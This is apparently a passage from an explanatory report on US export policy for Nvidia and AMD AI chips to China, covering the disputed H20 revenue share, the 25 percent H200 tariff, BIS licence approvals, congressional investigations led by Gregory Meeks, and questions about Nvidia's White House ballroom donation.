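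Teter had an obvious interest in describing the company as law-abiding, particularly to lawmakers who were investigating it. But his account matches what Kress had said 15 months earlier, when Nvidia faced no congressional inquiry of this kind. His account also means that Trump announced the payment as settled when Nvidia, one of the two companies involved, did not consider itself bound to make it.

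According to ABC News, Meeks said on 6 December, the day before the transcript came out, that Teter's response to the original proposal had been, "No, it is illegal and unconstitutional." This is a fair summary. In the passages Gooding quotes, Teter used less dramatic wording and began by saying that no law required the payment, but he then named a statute and a constitutional provision that he believed forbade it.

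Meeks was not always clear about which deal Teter had rejected. Teter's quoted refusal concerned 15 percent of H20 revenue, but Meeks went straight on to say that officials "came up with a system" to authorise a 25 percent share of profit, treating the H20 proposal and the later H200 charge as one transaction. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026) reports other remarks in which he distinguished the two chips, saying that Teter considered the government's share of H20 sales illegal and that Nvidia had used a workaround for the H200.

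Demanding an unlawful payment is also different from collecting one. Gooding pointed out that Teter's testimony does not show that the administration unlawfully collected any money from Nvidia. Meeks's best wording of his criticism allows for this: "They were trying to do something illegal" (quoted in Shilov, 2026, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*).

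### What Nvidia and AMD sold

The government would have received little from Nvidia in any case. By November 2025 the company had earned about $50 million from H20s under its new licences, according to a summary of its quarterly filing by Game Industry Library (2025), and 15 percent of that is $7.5 million. From late January to late April 2026, Nvidia shipped no data-centre chips of the H20's generation to China.

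AMD sold more, reporting about $390 million of MI308 revenue from China in the fourth quarter of 2025. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said the orders dated from earlier in the year and that AMD had shipped them once it received a licence (Sun, 2026). AMD expected another $100 million in the first quarter of 2026 but could not count on any after that.

It remains unclear whether AMD paid the government. Su said in December 2025 that AMD was prepared to pay the 15 percent on its MI308 shipments, but the sales figures do not show whether it did. Fifteen percent of the fourth-quarter revenue from those shipments would have been $58.5 million, nearly eight times what Nvidia would have owed. Teter's testimony settles the question only for Nvidia. If AMD did pay, the objection would apply to an actual charge for licences rather than an attempt to impose one, and AMD would have grounds to seek a refund.

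### China's response to the H20

Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China after the ban ended. The Chinese government's new campaign against buying the chip is probably the main reason Nvidia did not. The company earned $50 million under the new licences, less than one percent of the roughly $7 billion of H20s that it sold or could not deliver in the quarter of the April ban. The chip's usefulness had not fallen nearly that much in half a year, and estimates of Huawei's output give no reason to think that Chinese manufacturers could have replaced it so quickly.

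The 15 percent charge explains little of the fall, since Nvidia had licences and did not intend to pay. The fall may also have occurred partly because only some Chinese customers had licences, and some may have stocked up before the April ban. In November Kress blamed geopolitical problems for the large orders that never arrived, but also mentioned growing competition in China. AMD's sales are weak evidence that Chinese demand had survived, because its customers had placed their orders earlier in the year.

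Chinese officials may also have been holding out for better chips. The Congressional Research Service suggested in September 2025 that China might use its stated security concerns about the H20 to press for technical disclosures and access to more advanced chips. It noted that Beijing had also effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia designed for China, and that China's market regulator had accused Nvidia of breaking antitrust commitments. In December, Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200.

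## The H200 approval and Meeks's investigation

On 8 December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has the same processor design as the H100 but more and faster memory. It has roughly seven times the computing throughput of the H20, based on Windsor's estimate for the H20.

The administration's main defence of the H20 sales therefore no longer applied. In July, Lutnick had said the US did not sell China even its second- or third-best chips, but the H200 was Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule*. Only the newer Blackwell generation remained off limits.

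The H200 decision, like the H20 one, followed trade talks with Beijing and a meeting with Huang. Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea at the end of October, and by 21 November the press was reporting that officials were considering H200 sales. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang met privately with Trump and Republican senators shortly before the announcement.

### How the 25 percent charge became a regulation

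Huang later testified about how he and Trump had set the rate. "President Trump started at 50 percent," he said, as quoted in Raw Story's *'Do you have a memory disorder?'* (2026). Huang suggested 15 percent, the H20 rate, and Trump settled on 25 percent. Huang said a 50 percent charge would have made it very difficult for Nvidia to make any profit.

Nvidia had refused to make the H20 payment partly because no regulation required it, but the administration wrote rules for H200 sales. On 13 January 2026, BIS announced that it would consider H200 applications case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. Applicants had to show that the sales would not reduce the chip production available to US customers and that the Chinese buyer had export compliance procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips.

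On 14 January, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips that included the H200, using a law that allows tariffs on imports for national security reasons. The tariff applies to H200s bound for China from Taiwan because they have to enter the United States for testing. Trump exempted chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so the tariff fell mainly on chips that would leave the country again.

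Two days earlier, Amo and Meeks had asked Lutnick how he could charge for licences when ECRA forbids it. The tariff was a clever answer because it is formally an import tax rather than a licence fee, and the Export Clause forbids only taxes on exports.

Meeks regards the regulation as a workaround that officials devised after Teter objected to the H20 payment. Huang, however, said it was "a regulation" rather than a revenue share or an agreement, ABC News reported.

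Huang is right about the legal form. But he had negotiated the rate with the President, which companies do not normally do with tariffs, and Trump had announced the charge as a share of revenue five weeks before the rules appeared. A challenger could argue that a tariff collected almost entirely on goods that will be re-exported is an export tax in practice. The testing condition strengthens that argument, because it removes the defence that chips going straight from Taiwan to China never leave a US state. The government could reply that the tariff is due on entry, wherever the chip goes next, and that the President has statutory authority over imports that he lacked for the H20 payment. The H200 charge therefore has a stronger legal basis than the H20 charge, but Meeks's objection to the incentive it creates still applies.

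### The demand for licensing records

By then, Meeks had begun to use his right to see BIS's files. On 22 December 2025, he and Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Kessler, the head of BIS. According to Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025), they asked him to provide, by 12 January, the H200 licence applications, any approvals and their conditions, and the evidence behind each decision. They also asked him to brief their committees before BIS approved any H200 licence.

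The letter was more practical than the one Meeks had signed in July. It quoted the Justice Department, which was prosecuting chip smugglers and had recently described H200s as "integral to modern military applications". Meeks and Warren argued that approving H200 sales to China would conflict with ECRA's military aim.

The deadline passed without the records, and BIS announced its new licensing policy the next day.

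### The January hearing and Mast's bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on 14 January. Its Republican chair, Brian Mast of Florida, warned that if Nvidia could sell its chips freely to China, the Chinese Communist Party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". But he defended the new rule against Democratic criticism. He said BIS would approve no chips for a military end user, and that the rule had controls to stop certain users from accessing the chips remotely.

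Meeks called the policy a strategic mistake. He pointed out that the Justice Department had just broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China. He was also "skeptical that the administration will pick the right customers from the start".

Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, testified that the ban on military use would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce". Because China deliberately combines civilian and military industry, a chip sold to a civilian buyer may eventually benefit the military. Mast's defence depended on BIS being able to tell civilian from military use.

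On 21 January, the committee advanced a bill by Mast to give Congress more oversight of AI chip exports. Despite the exchange with Mast, Meeks joined other Democrats in supporting it after an amendment barred sales of the chips to China and other foreign adversaries for two years, according to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

The bill does not appear to have become law. On 4 December 2026, Mast and Moolenaar were still saying that Congress "must act to pass export control legislation before the end of the year", but did not name a bill. Bills that Congress has not passed expire when its term ends in early January 2027, so a member would have to introduce this one again.

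### The first H200 licence

Nvidia disclosed on 25 February 2026 that the government had approved a sale. In March, Meeks and Warren said they had finally received information about the first licence and were "now more concerned than ever" that the administration was undercutting national security. Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee said the records had arrived nearly two months late.

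ECRA's secrecy rule prevented Meeks and Warren from explaining what had alarmed them. Their statement is evidence that BIS missed a deadline, but the public cannot judge from it whether the first approval was a mistake.

### What BIS approved

On 19 November 2026, Mast used ECRA to publish licensing records himself. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The records cover two chips, the H200 and AMD's MI325X, from December 2025 to May 2026, and the committee's totals combine the two.

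J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the exact figures as 3,444,160 chips requested and 879,868 approved, across 21 approved applications. BIS had approved about 26 percent of the chips requested, but it had not necessarily refused the rest, since some applications may still have been pending. In one application, filed 11 days after Trump's announcement, Nvidia asked to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent.

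The approvals for four large Chinese companies attracted the most criticism:

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |

All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) quoted Chris McGuire, a former US official, as saying that their share "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". The Commerce Department replied that its January rule had imposed significant additional security requirements on applicants.

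The records partly support Meeks's doubt about the choice of customers. Some of the buyers were added to the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approval for Tencent is harder to excuse, because the Pentagon had listed it in January 2025. Being on the list does not prove that a company will use a particular chip for military purposes, so the approvals do not necessarily break the rule Mast had defended. But they show that the phrase "military end user" offers little protection if it excludes companies that the Pentagon itself links to the Chinese military.

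McGuire spoke of chips "sent to China", but BIS's records mark the approved licences "Approved, not shipped", and Kessler told the committee in July 2026 that there had been "very few" shipments. Reuters has since reported, in the story AsiaOne carried, that several major Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia says it has stopped shipping them to China. Beijing was partly responsible for the small number of shipments, as it was with the H20. Nextgov cited a January Reuters report that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chips were not allowed into the country. The 25 percent charge has probably raised far less than the number of approvals would suggest.

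Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, said that Kessler sent him draft national security conditions for H200 sales licences around early 2026. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which edited them. Kessler then asked Teter to present the companies' position on a call between US agencies. This account comes from the Republican majority's summary of Teter's interview, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

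BIS normally lets an applicant comment on proposed licence conditions, and a condition that no buyer can meet is useless. But BIS was consulting the buyers through the seller, and both had an interest in weak conditions. How much this mattered depends on which edits BIS accepted, and the summary does not identify any.

### The interviews of December 2026

By the end of November, Congress was also investigating whether the Singapore-based company Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

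On 1 December, Meeks and three other House members questioned Huang under oath in an interview that lasted nearly 12 hours. Meeks summarised it that evening in *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026). Three days later the Republican chairs released the 253-page transcript, so readers can check some of his summary against it.

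Meeks reported that Huang, after earlier denials, now agreed that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The Republicans were more cautious, writing in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) that Huang had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, but would not say whether he stood by his 2025 statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Huang was more direct at a Senate hearing two days later: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

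In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written evidence to the Senate, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so.

Smuggling is a separate issue from licensed H200 sales, but a licence for one buyer means little if the chip can end up with another. Teter confirmed that Chinese customers had asked Nvidia to use two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, which the committee described as possible smuggling fronts. According to the majority's summary, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. Preventing it is very important if the government's main safeguard is to exclude military users there.

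The transcript also supports Meeks on Huang's messages, which Huang said he routinely deletes. Meeks inferred that the deleted messages "likely included texts with the president", but Huang could not say whether they did.

Other parts of Meeks's account rest on his word. He said the White House had given Huang guidance on his testimony, including a reminder to be "thoughtful", which Meeks took as an attempt to limit what Huang said. He also said Huang had promised to preserve future messages with Trump and senior officials. *Huang Told Congress Trump Sought a Cut of Nvidia's China Chip Sales* (Davis, 2026) relayed Meeks's earlier claim that Trump had first asked for 50 percent, and the transcript confirmed it two days later.

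### The ballroom donation

In October 2025, Nvidia committed $25 million to the ballroom Trump was building at the White House. Meeks said on 1 December 2026 that the administration had solicited the money shortly before it allowed H200 sales. He later told ABC News that the approval came "a month or two" after the donation.

The transcript supports the claim that there was a request. Huang said that "someone from the White House contacted someone on my team", according to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026). The caller "presented options of what other people have done", and Nvidia's board chose $25 million. Novaknown reports that Meeks also said Trump had solicited the gift himself. The transcript does not support that claim, since Huang testified that Trump had not asked him personally.

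*Nvidia Sought Secrecy for $25 Million Trump Ballroom Donation, Records Show* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that NBC News, citing one unnamed person, identified the caller as Meredith O'Rourke, a longtime Trump fundraiser. The Washington Post obtained records showing that Nvidia asked for anonymity. However, Huang publicly acknowledged the donation at a conference in late October 2025, telling reporters that he was "incredibly proud and delighted to help contribute", NOTUS reported. He did not reveal the amount.

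Huang denies any connection between the donation and the H200 approval. In the interview, he said conversations about donations and export controls "were completely independent and unrelated". He told the Senate the money was for "the United States ballroom", not Trump's.

The timing is suspicious, but it does not show that the gift bought the approval. Trump had already reversed the H20 ban in July, three months before Nvidia gave the money, so he was open to selling chips to China without the gift. The October truce with Xi could also explain the H200 decision. Nvidia was also one of many donors. Novaknown cites a leaked spreadsheet that lists 67 donations worth $333 million.

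Huang's denial does not settle the matter either. The White House asked for money while Nvidia was waiting for a decision that Huang said was Trump's to make. Huang had estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion, 2,000 times the size of the gift. A company in that position has an obvious reason to agree, even if nobody mentions chips. Records of how the White House reached the H200 decision would be better evidence than Huang's recollection, particularly since he told investigators "I do not recall" 138 times.

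### Meeks's plans for 2027

Meeks told ABC News that he would continue the investigation when he becomes chair. He said Huang had agreed to cooperate, possibly by appearing again, and to make Nvidia's employees and records available. Meeks also wants to know why the administration did not vet H200 applications more carefully, why it adopted no new rules against chip smuggling, and what Nvidia and the administration said to each other and when.

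A Democratic majority will give him more power to find out. He should have the votes to publish BIS's confidential files, and his committee will be able to subpoena witnesses who refuse to appear. The Senate Banking Committee may question Lutnick, an important witness, sooner. It has authorised a subpoena for him if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Meeks told ABC News, however, that his first priority as chair would be ending the war in Iran, so the committee will have to divide its time between that and Nvidia.
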